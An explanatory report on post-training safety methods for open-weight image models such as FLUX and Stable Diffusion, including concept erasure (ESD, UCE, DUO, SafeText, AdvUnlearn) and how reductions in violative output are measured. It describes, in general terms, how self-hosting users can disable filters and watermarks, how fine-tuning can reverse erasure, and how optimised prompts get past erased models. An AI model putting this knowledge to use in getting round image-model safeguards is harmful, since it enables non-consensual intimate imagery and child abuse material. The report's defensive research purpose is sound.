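# Post-training safety mitigations for open-weight image models: how far they reduce vulnerabilities and whether the reductions last

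## What is an open-weight image model, and where can safeguards be placed?

An image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture, or alters a picture that the user supplies. The model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, or "weights", without the developer's involvement. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests and get images back. Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models are among the best-known open-weight families.

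People who have a model's weights can run it on their own machines and generate anything it is able to produce, with nobody checking. Some developers therefore train their models further before release, so that they produce sexual, abusive or otherwise prohibited imagery less often. This change to the weights is called a post-training mitigation. Black Forest Labs reports that such training removed most of the vulnerabilities testers had found in its FLUX.2 models. But people who download a model can also train it, which changes the same weights.

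### How the generator makes an image

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes the general form of a modern image generator, which has three parts. A text encoder, usually a pretrained language model, converts the prompt into a list of vectors. A denoising network, guided by those vectors, produces the image in a compressed form called the latent. An autoencoder, often called a VAE (variational autoencoder), converts between the latent and ordinary pixels.

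The compression began as a way to save computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that the strongest diffusion models of the time worked directly on pixels and often took hundreds of GPU days to train, with much of that time spent on detail the eye barely registers. They trained an autoencoder once to remove that detail, then ran the diffusion model on the compressed images. With eightfold downsampling, an image 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 cells square. In Stable Diffusion, which grew out of this work, the denoising network had about 860 million parameters and the text encoder 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Current models use the same basic design but are far larger. FLUX.2 uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral to process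 the prompt, a newly trained autoencoder, and a transformer as the denoising network, according to Black Forest Labs' launch announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025). In the largest open version, the transformer has 32 billion parameters.

To generate an image, the program first fills the latent grid with random numbers, or noise. The denoising network takes in this grid, the current noise level and the encoded prompt, and estimates which way to move the numbers to bring them closer to a real image matching the text. The program takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process. After some tens of steps the noise is gone, and the autoencoder decodes the latent into a picture. For editing, the autoencoder also encodes the user's picture, and the denoising network takes it as input alongside the noisy grid. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier FLUX model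 that generates and edits images with one network. Text-to-image generation (T2I) and image-to-image generation or editing (I2I) can therefore share the same weights, and a safeguard has to work for both.

Training runs on captioned images. The developer adds a known amount of random noise to the latent of a training image, has the network estimate that noise, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. Rombach and colleagues' version of the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is in slightly simplified notation

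$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,c)\rVert^2\;\right]$$

Here $z$ is the latent of a training image, $c$ its encoded caption, $\epsilon$ the added noise, $t$ the noise level, $z_t$ the noisy mixture, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the noise estimated by a network with weights $\theta$. In flow-matching models such as FLUX, the network instead estimates $\epsilon-z$, the direction of the straight line from the clean image to the noise, and the program follows that line backwards.

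The training formula is the same whatever the picture shows. A network learns to draw a naked body the same way it learns to draw a bicycle, from images and captions, and no separate component holds the forbidden material for a developer to delete. Users apply the same formula when they train the model on their own pictures.

### What users ordinarily do with the weights

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of images. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and produces a second model as big as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft paper on language models, introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer parameters. The method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0+BA$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix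 and a rank of 4, $B$ and $A$ together hold 8,000 numbers, while the full matrix holds a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each adaptation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can keep this add-on as a separate file or merge it into the model's weights, and can later subtract it and add another. Users of image models also adopted the method. One person can train an adaptation and share it as a small download with thousands of others, who don't need to train anything themselves.

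The most common reason to fine-tune an image model is personalisation, which means teaching it to draw a particular subject or style that it did not know. *DreamBooth* (2022) showed that three to five pictures of a subject are enough. Fine-tuning ties the subject to a unique identifier, a label that the user can then write into any prompt to place the same dog or teapot in a new scene. The demonstrations used animals and objects, but the procedure also works on faces. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large and mostly harmless trade in stylised avatars, fan art and thematic illustration, much of it on platforms that fine-tune models for the customer.

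Developers encourage all this. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the October 2026 announcement of a newer open model, presents the base version as built for fine-tuning, with LoRA training supported from the day of release. That model generates images on ordinary gaming graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, and the documentation for an older small model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, gives a figure of about 13 gigabytes. So a safeguard that fails under fine-tuning fails in normal, advertised use, whether or not the user means harm.

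Newer models also need less training for personalisation. FLUX.2 accepts up to ten reference images along with the prompt and can copy a person's appearance directly from them. This matters for safety testing because someone who wants to misuse a photograph may no longer have to fine-tune the model.

### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can add safeguards at four points in a model's life. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which describes the company's own safety work, covers these points in order, and they apply equally well to other developers' models.

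| Layer | What the developer does | Where it sits | Can a self-hosting user leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes sexual and known abuse images before the main training | In the weights | No, though later training can supply what was missing |
| Post-training | Trains the model further to suppress chosen concepts | In the weights | No, though later training can weaken it |
| Filters at deployment | Supplies software that checks prompts and finished images | Beside the weights | Yes |
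| Monitoring after release | Looks for misuse, requests takedowns, bans accounts | Outside the model | Yes, by working in private |

At the first layer, Black Forest Labs filters several categories of nude and pornographic material out of its training images, along with known abuse images, which it works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, to identify. The company says it does this because a model may reproduce harmful features from its training images or combine lawful features into an unlawful image. The second possibility limits what filtering can do, because each element of a prohibited image can be innocent on its own.

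Post-training comes next, with several rounds of fine-tuning aimed at both text prompts and uploaded pictures. Both of these safeguards are stored in the weights file, so every copy of the model includes them. Anyone who runs the model as downloaded gets them without installing or agreeing to anything.

Filters are programs separate from the model, often classifiers, that check the prompt before generation or the image afterwards. According to the model card (the documentation published with a model's files) for the largest open version, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the files include filters for sexual content, and the licence requires filtering or manual review. The company says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they comply. This gives it some leverage over a business with a public website but very little over someone running the model at home. The two smallest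 FLUX.2 models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no filtering clause, and Black Forest Labs expects people to run the small models locally most often.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call content filters very valuable to release with a model but trivial to disable. Partly for that reason, they leave filters out of their survey, which covers safeguards with distinct implications for open weights. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish between external detectors for image models and changes to the models' parameters. The watermarking example that ships with FLUX.2 [dev] is also removable, because it is part of the code that runs the model. How well filters perform when they are kept running is a separate question, which is important for websites that offer these models to the public.

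Monitoring after release is most effective on a company's own service, where the company can see requests and close accounts. Elsewhere, Black Forest Labs can look for sites and services that misuse its models and send takedown requests, but it can't see what happens on a private computer. Casper and colleagues list this lack of central monitoring as a basic difference between open and closed models.

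If a self-hosting user ignores the other layers, then only the first two remain, and even those are not permanent. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them difficult. How difficult it is in practice for image models is an empirical question.

### Why testing centres on two kinds of image

Two categories of prohibited output recur in developers' safety testing. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) here means synthetic sexual or nude pictures of an identifiable person who has not agreed to them. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any imagery, including synthetic imagery, that depicts a child sexually.

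Testers need rules that a person can apply to an image. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs had human labellers judge potential NCII on factors including whether the output showed someone in a state of undress who was still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded images or general knowledge. Consent is not among the named factors, since labellers cannot determine it from an image. For potential CSAM, the labellers considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the frame, and other sexual, suggestive, abusive or obscene features. The company describes this second test as consistent with legal definitions. Both tests are working rules for sorting outputs, so a count of "potential" NCII or CSAM is not a count of criminal offences.

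The law is one reason for the focus. Black Forest Labs treats both categories as unlawful content, but lets developers adjust filters for content such as gore to suit their own risks and legitimate uses. A horror film studio, for example, may need gory images. Sexual images of children have no comparable legitimate use, so a developer can aim to prevent all of them without debating where to draw the line.

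The other reason is how people have already used open models. Casper and colleagues, drawing on work by the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. The editing features described above also lend themselves to NCII, because software that can change a person's clothes in a product photograph while keeping the face consistent is close to software that can remove the clothes. In 2025, Batifol and colleagues named the same two harms as the targets of safety training for FLUX.1 Kontext. Academic studies often target a broader and legally simpler category, such as sexually explicit imagery in general, so their figures do not translate directly into rates for NCII or CSAM.

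### Why a release cannot be recalled

When a closed model turns out to be harmful, the company can change it for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues give an example from language models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do this for everyone using its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could stop distributing the model, which would make it harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using and sharing their copies.

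Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it cannot fully withdraw every copy of its models if someone discovers a vulnerability after release. The company says that three open models its founders contributed to have been downloaded more than 400 million times in total. The Hugging Face page for FLUX.2 [dev] has shown over 220,000 downloads in a single month, along with 19 fine-tuned versions and 16 adapters published by other people. A corrected model would not replace these copies, and users who preferred the uncorrected one could keep it. If a developer wants the weights themselves to include a safeguard, it therefore has to train it in before the first download.

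## How does post-training teach an image model not to produce something?

Post-training can teach a language model to answer some requests with a sentence such as "I can't help with that" instead of the requested content. An image model produces a picture for every request, so it can refuse only by producing a picture that leaves out what the user asked for.

### What a refusal looks like

An image model trained not to produce something can respond to a request for it in several ways. It may ignore part of the prompt, drawing a clothed figure on a beach when asked for a nude one. It may crop the scene at the shoulders. It may obscure the content. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) describes an earlier method, SafeGen, that trains a model on harmful images and mosaic versions of them until unsafe prompts yield mosaics. The model may also substitute something harmless. *Unified Concept Editing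 in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) redirects the names of individual artists to plain "art". Finally, the model may produce a corrupted image. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports completely corrupted images when its own safety-trained model was attacked with an optimised input vector.

The early Stable Diffusion software came closest to an explicit refusal, because it returned a black image when its safety checker detected unsafe content. But the checker was a separate filter that ran after the model had generated the image.

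A user often can't tell from the picture alone whether the model refused or made a mistake. If the prompt asks for a nude figure on a beach and the picture shows a clothed one, the cause may be safety training or a failure to follow the prompt. Testers have the same problem, so they judge what the picture shows rather than whether the model refused. Damage to the model can also look like safety, because a model that can no longer draw people will score very well on a nudity test.

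ESD, UCE, DUO, SafeText, SafeR-CLIP and AdvUnlearn, the methods explained below, all change the images a model produces. None of them trains a model to decline in words, which a model that outputs both text and images could in principle do.

### Two terms, one to suppress and one to preserve

Most of these methods fit a common pattern. The developer trains the model on the sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{suppress}}(\theta)+\gamma\,L_{\text{preserve}}(\theta)$$

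The suppression loss is small when the model no longer draws the prohibited content. The preservation loss is small when the model still behaves like the original on everything else, and the weight $\gamma$ sets how heavily damage counts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use a preservation loss that is easy to read, here in the notation of the training formula above:

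$$L_{\text{preserve}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\tilde c)\rVert^2\;\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\tilde c$ for a harmless prompt from a prepared list. At each step the program compares the noise that the original model and the one being trained estimate for the same prompt, and penalises any difference. The list held 243 prompts after a language model had removed any related to the concept being erased. No list covers everything a model can draw, so the method relies on the protection spreading to prompts that aren't listed.

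The methods differ in what they train the model to generate in place of the unwanted content and in which weights they update. Some omit the preservation loss and limit the damage in other ways, such as training fewer weights.

### Steering away from a named concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the starting point for much of the later work. It needs no images, only the name of the concept. The aim is a model that draws an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

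$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a diffusion model. But Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c\mid x)$ in terms of $P(x\mid c)$ and $P(x)$, and the gradients of their logarithms correspond to noise estimates, which the network already produces. That gives a training target for the edited model whenever the prompt names the concept:

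$$\text{target}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t)\bigr]$$

The estimate without $c$ is the unconditional prediction, which the original model makes for an empty prompt. The conditional prediction is the one it makes when the prompt names the concept. The difference between the two, in brackets, is what naming the concept adds to the picture, and ESD subtracts it.

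For example, the original model might predict 0.2 for one number in the latent grid when the prompt is empty and 0.5 when the prompt names the concept. Naming the concept adds 0.3, so at strength 1 the target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, and the edited model should move 0.3 in the opposite direction. At strength 3 the target would be −0.7. At strength 0 it would be 0.2, and the model would treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

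Generation software then magnifies the effect. It usually exaggerates the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions to make pictures follow their prompts more closely, a technique called classifier-free guidance. Gandikota and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5 when they tested image quality. At that scale, the original model's final value would be 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, the edited model's value would be 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05. The same happens across the whole grid at every step, and the picture moves away from the shapes and textures associated with the concept. What appears instead depends on the starting noise and the rest of the prompt.

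In each training step, the model being trained partly denoises an image, using the concept's name as the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then estimates the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once without. The program combines the two estimates into the target and adjusts the trainable weights to bring the model's own noise estimate closer to it. All the training material comes from what the original model has already learned about the concept.

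Gandikota and colleagues offered two versions, both of which change only the denoising network. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the encoded prompt influences the picture. It takes effect mainly when the prompt names the concept, so it suits removing a particular artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help draw a concept whether or not the prompt names it. The team recommended ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity.

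ESD-u has a wider reach, but it also does more damage to other concepts. In one experiment the researchers erased ten everyday objects one at a time, each from a fresh copy of the model. An image classifier then recognised the other nine in 63 percent of pictures on average, down from 78 percent. Erasing the French horn did the most harm, cutting that figure from 76 to 49 percent. The erasure could also be shallow, as when the model removed the crosses from churches but still drew the buildings. Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 removed nine percentage points more nudity, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7 to 34 percent.

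ESD has no preservation loss, and several successors tried less disruptive targets. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for replacing the erased concept with completely unrelated content and for disrupting the layout of pictures that don't involve the concept. SDD instead trains the model towards its prediction for the empty prompt, which corresponds to strength 0 in the formula. Concept ablation trains it towards a broader "anchor" concept, such as "dog" for a breed. That gives the model something sensible to draw, but according to *All but One* the change also affects neighbouring concepts.

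Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as safe to distribute because users could not easily circumvent it, even with access to the weights. That claim is fair when ESD is compared with filters, but it doesn't hold against further training. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training can weaken or reverse the erasure.

### Editing the attention weights with a formula

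ESD adjusts weights over many training steps. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the 2023 method that redirected artists' names to "art", calculates the new weights in a single step and takes less than a minute. This is possible because UCE changes only a small part of the network where the mathematics is simple.

In a cross-attention layer, the network multiplies each vector of the encoded prompt by two matrices. One produces a "key", which determines where in the picture a word applies. The other produces a "value", which determines what the word contributes there. UCE replaces both matrices in each such layer. Call an old matrix $W_0$ and its replacement $W$. The developer chooses a set $E$ of concepts to edit, a destination $c_i^*$ for each, and a set $P$ of concepts to protect. The method then looks for the matrix that minimises

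$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2$$

The two sums are the suppression and preservation losses again. The first asks the layer to respond to an unwanted concept as it used to respond to the destination. The second asks it to respond to protected concepts as before. Both are squared errors of a linear function, so the problem has an exact solution, like fitting a straight line to points:

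$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\in E}W_0c_i^*c_i^{T}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^{T}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Gandikota and colleagues mapped nudity to the empty prompt. A prompt that combines "nudity" with other words should then produce the rest of the scene, with little influence from that word. The method needs only text: the names of the concepts to edit, the text to map each one to, and the names of the concepts to protect.

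UCE has the same weakness as ESD-x because both change only how the network responds to the prompt. In the UCE paper's tests, the method suppressed about as much nudity as ESD-x and less than ESD-u. But after a model was edited to suppress nudity, its images for ordinary prompts stayed closer to the original model's with UCE than with either version of ESD.

The damage appears after many edits. The researchers erased growing numbers of artists from a pool of 1,000, protected the rest, and measured image quality with FID, which is how far a set of generated images is from a reference set (lower is better). FID was 14.5 for the original model, 15.1 after 100 erasures, and 72.4 after 500. Each additional artist erased was also one fewer protected, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra erasures or the reduced protection caused the damage.

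Later methods raised the limit or made the edits more precise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes MACE, which combines formula-based edits with small trained adapters to remove up to 100 concepts, and EMCID, which scales to more than 1,000 changes. RECE addresses the risk that some other input may still lead to the erased concept. According to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), after each edit it calculates the input vector that an attacker might use, so that the next edit can cover that vector too. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the UCE calculation so that the edited matrix is sparse, with many entries at zero.

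### Training on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures

Park and colleagues developed Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) to address a weakness that ESD and UCE share. Both identify the unwanted content by its name, but there are many synonyms and indirect expressions for nudity, and no developer can list them all. Because a model may stop responding to one word and still be able to generate a naked body, DUO trains on pictures instead.

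A model trained only to avoid a photograph of a nude woman in a forest might also learn to avoid women and forests. DUO therefore pairs each unsafe picture with a safe one that matches it in most other respects, so that the model learns from their differences what to avoid. To make the safe picture, the program adds enough noise to the unsafe one to blur its details but keep its broad composition, then denoises it while steering away from the unsafe concept.

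The training borrows from language models, where developers often use pairs of better and worse answers to teach a preference. Park and colleagues treat the safe picture $x^+$ as the preferred answer and the unsafe one $x^-$ as the rejected answer. For any picture $x$ with noised latent $z_t$, define how much worse the new model is than the original at estimating the noise:

$$d_\theta(x)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t)\rVert^2$$

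The suppression loss is then

$$L_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(-\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x^+)-d_\theta(x^-)\,]\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the new model stays to the original. Before training, both values of $d$ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and the model's error on the unsafe picture rises by 2 while its error on the safe one stays the same, the loss falls to 0.13. Training thus rewards the model for getting worse at the unsafe picture relative to the safe one.

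The model can become worse at drawing in general without raising this loss. If the errors on both pictures rise by 2, the difference is zero and the loss returns to 0.69, its starting value. Park and colleagues found that the loss did not protect the model's other abilities well enough, so they added a preservation loss, which requires the old and new models to agree when the input is pure noise. Pure noise contains no trace of any particular picture, so this constraint should not prevent the model from forgetting unsafe details. Without the preservation loss, and with a low $\beta$, ordinary prompts produced unrecognisable images.

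DUO trains a LoRA add-on inside the denoising network and skips the cross-attention layers, so that the change depends as little as possible on the wording of a prompt. The researchers recommend that developers of open models apply it before releasing the weights. When used to remove nudity, it left FID on ordinary prompts almost unchanged, at 13.6 to 13.7 against 13.5 for the original model. Violence was harder to remove because it covers so many different scenes. The researchers had to divide it into four narrower themes, train an add-on for each and merge them. At the stronger of their two recommended settings, FID rose to 18.3.

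Because the method works on visual features, it could also affect harmless lookalikes of the unwanted content. Park and colleagues checked whether a model trained against bloody scenes could still draw ketchup and strawberry jam. They reported that it could, but they acknowledge that a model may get worse at drawing harmless things that look too similar to the unwanted content.

The need for unsafe pictures also limits this training in practice. A developer can generate adult nudity for it, but making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, so a company can't simply assemble training pairs for CSAM.

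More recent methods still score outputs but change how the model learns from the scores. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as maximising a reward, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, to erase several concepts at once. Both target flow-matching models such as FLUX.

### Changing how the model reads the prompt

Other methods retrain the text encoder and leave the denoising network unchanged. The denoising network can still generate everything it could before, but the retrained encoder gives it different vectors for unsafe prompts.

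SafeText works entirely with text. Hu and colleagues collected 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts and trained the encoder $\tau$ against its frozen original $\tau_0$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[d_s(\tau(p_s),\tau_0(p_s))\bigr]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[d_u(\tau(p_u),\tau_0(p_u))\bigr]$$

The first part keeps the vector for each safe prompt $p_s$ close to its old position. The second part has a minus sign, so training pushes the vector for each unsafe prompt $p_u$ away from its old position. Hu and colleagues used ordinary distance for safe prompts, because both the length and the direction of a vector affect the picture. For unsafe prompts they considered only direction and trained the new vector to be at right angles to the old one. They supported this choice with an experiment in which they changed the vectors of unsafe prompts by a fixed amount. Rotating the vectors removed nearly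 all the nudity, while lengthening them removed about a third.

SafeText moves an unsafe prompt's vector away from its original position without specifying where it should end up. The denoising network then turns the new vector into a picture that may have little to do with the request. For safe prompts, Hu and colleagues compared pictures from before and after training using LPIPS, a score for visual difference in which 0 means identical. SafeText scored about 0.21, and six rival methods scored between 0.50 and 0.67. SafeText therefore changed the pictures much less than the other methods did, but users would still notice a difference when they reused the same prompt and starting noise.

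SafeR-CLIP does choose a safe target for each unsafe caption. It modifies CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders that give a caption and a matching picture similar vectors in a shared space. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads prompts with CLIP's text encoder. An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, assigned each unsafe caption to a fixed safe one, which could have a very different meaning. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a gun on a table beside a child, which Safe-CLIP's training data paired with a caption about a cake on a table beside some fruit. Forcing such distant meanings together distorts the space around them.

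SafeR-CLIP searches the safe captions for the one nearest in meaning and uses that as the destination. For the gun caption it finds a child sitting at a table with some food. The loss for an unsafe picture $v$, its unsafe caption $u$ and the nearest safe caption $s$ is

$$\log\bigl(1+\exp(\cos(v,u)-\cos(v,s))\bigr)$$

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The loss falls as the picture's vector turns from the unsafe caption towards the safe one. A matching loss trains the text encoder, and further losses hold the rest of the space in place. Training starts with the unsafe captions whose safe partners are closest and adds harder cases later. All of this requires more data than the other methods do: about 169,000 sets, each with a safe picture and caption and an unsafe picture and caption. The trained weights are LoRA add-ons to both encoders.

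Safety fine-tuning made CLIP worse at recognizing images. Yousaf and colleagues measured how accurately each version classified pictures from eleven datasets without being trained on them specifically. The original CLIP scored 74.3 percent, Safe-CLIP 52.2 and SafeR-CLIP 60.2, so SafeR-CLIP recovered about 8 of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP had lost. A version fine-tuned only on the safe pictures and captions scored 67.3, which suggests that around half of SafeR-CLIP's remaining loss comes from fine-tuning on this dataset and the other half from the safety training. In image generation, SafeR-CLIP suppressed unsafe content about as well as Safe-CLIP did.

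Yousaf and colleagues also put the retrained image encoder into LLaVA, an open model that describes pictures, and its captions for explicit photographs became milder. The model is still substituting safer content, here text, because the training data pair unsafe captions with safe ones and don't teach it to decline.

In an open model, a safeguard built only into the text encoder depends on users keeping the retrained encoder. The encoder is a separate component, so they can replace it.

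### Training against hostile prompts

An erased model may avoid the forbidden content on ordinary prompts but still produce it when someone searches for wording that gets around the erasure. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvUnlearn, includes that search in training, as the inner of two nested loops. The inner loop looks for a small change to the prompt that makes the current model produce what the original model would have produced for the forbidden concept. The outer loop then applies the ESD loss to the altered prompt, together with the preservation loss on harmless prompts. As the model changes, old attacks stop working and the inner loop searches for new ones.

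The preservation loss was essential to image quality. When Zhang and colleagues first tried adversarial training with ESD alone, attacks succeeded less often, but FID worsened from 18.2 to 26.5 and images from harmless prompts were visibly worse. Adding the 243 harmless prompts brought FID back to 19.9 but removed much of the added resistance to attacks.

Moving the training from the denoising network to the text encoder gave a better balance between image quality and resistance to attack. FID was 19.3, against 16.7 for the original model, and attacks succeeded far less often than against ESD. The improvement also depended on the preservation loss, because plain ESD on the text encoder ruined image quality, with an FID of 59.1. Retraining the encoder's first layer was enough to remove an artistic style or an object, but removing nudity required retraining many more layers.

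One retrained encoder could be used in several models. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and inserted it into three related models without further training. It helped in all three, most in the nearly identical version 1.5 and less in two community models that differed more from the original. The main drawback is slow training. Each step took 79 seconds on a professional graphics card with a thorough search in the inner loop, and 12 seconds with a quicker search that gave weaker protection.

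SafeText reports worse side effects for AdvUnlearn than Zhang and colleagues did. In the SafeText tests, AdvUnlearn changed the images for safe prompts about as much as the methods that retrain the denoising network. Zhang and colleagues compared the generated images with real photographs, while Hu and colleagues compared them with the same model's images from before AdvUnlearn. The two results are compatible because a model can still produce good images after training changes them.

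### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX

Researchers developed nearly all of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model with a convolutional denoising network (a U-Net). FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers and flow matching. The table lists what each method changes and which models it has been tried on.

| Method | Weights changed | Training material | Tried on transformer-based flow models? |
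|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoising network, either the cross-attention layers or the rest | The concept's name | Yes, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 |
| UCE | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Names of concepts to edit and protect | Yes, as a baseline for such models |
| DUO | LoRA add-on to the denoising network, outside cross-attention | Pairs of unsafe and safe pictures | Yes, Stable Diffusion 3 |
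| SafeText | Text encoder | Safe and unsafe prompts | Not in Hu and colleagues' tests, which cover six models of the Stable Diffusion line |
| SafeR-CLIP | LoRA add-ons to CLIP's two encoders | Safe and unsafe pictures with captions | Not in Yousaf and colleagues' image-generation tests, which use Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | The concept's name and harmless prompts | Not in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three relatives |

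ESD's arithmetic still applies to flow models, since one can compare the model's predictions with and without the concept's name and subtract the difference. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of how that model schedules its denoising steps. By June 2026, *GEM* (2026) had run ESD on both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so the obstacle lay in the original implementation.

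Experience with applying ESD doesn't carry over to newer models. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text and image pass through shared attention layers, so ESD's division between prompt-related layers and the rest no longer fits. *GEM* describes the choice of trainable weights for these models as less settled, and its experiments needed different amounts of ESD training for nudity, celebrities and copyrighted characters. *GEM* left two other well-known methods, Receler and STEREO, out of its comparison because they or their existing code did not work on the newer models.

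EraseAnything was designed for FLUX. It trains a LoRA add-on with two suppression losses. One is the ESD loss, rewritten for flow models, and the other reduces attention between the image and the words naming the concept. *FlowErase-OPD* describes the optimisation as having two levels, with the lower level erasing the target concepts and the upper level preserving unrelated ones. This structure resembles AdvUnlearn's nested loops, but it balances erasure against preservation and involves no attacker.

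Results on FLUX.1 [dev] suggest that side effects remain a problem. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports tests on ten different sets of three objects, with each set removed together. Accuracy on objects that should have been preserved averaged about 55 percent with EraseAnything and 69 percent with ESD. With both methods, the targeted objects were still recognisable in a little over 20 percent of cases on average. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method, which removes the concept's direction from the model's predictions during generation instead of training the model. A user of an open model could leave that step out. *EraseAnything++* (2026) has since treated balancing erasure and preservation as an optimisation problem with several objectives.

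DUO needed less adaptation because it relies on pictures and the model's prediction errors, not on cross-attention. When Park and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3, FID on ordinary prompts improved slightly, from 21.8 to between 20.5 and 21.3. Some newer image generators build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, instead of using diffusion or flow. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) finds that UCE can work on any design with the right kind of linear attention layer, but MACE can't, because it depends on a diffusion model's denoising schedule.

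FLUX.2 also accepts pictures as input, which researchers have studied much less. The safety tests behind ESD, UCE, DUO, SafeText and AdvUnlearn all used text prompts. Retraining the text encoder changes how an editing model processes the written instruction, but not how it processes the uploaded photograph. The instruction may also seem innocuous and become a request for NCII only when combined with the person in the picture. Black Forest Labs' fine-tuning against uploaded pictures as well as prompts therefore goes beyond what these published methods were built to handle.

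## How is a reduction in vulnerability measured?

To find out whether safety training worked, a developer runs the model on the same test requests before and after the training and counts the violative outputs, the images that break the content policy. The share of images that do so is the violative rate. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, a study of training data whose first author works at Black Forest Labs, define such a rate as a probability. In slightly simplified notation,

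$$r=\Pr_{p\sim\Pi,\;x\sim M(p)}\bigl[\,J(x)=1\,\bigr]$$

A tester draws a prompt $p$ from a prompt set $\Pi$, the model $M$ generates an image $x$ from it, and a judge $J$ (a person or a program) returns 1 if the image breaks the policy. The share of images judged to break the policy depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model, so a tester could halve it by choosing milder prompts or a more lenient judge, without changing the weights.

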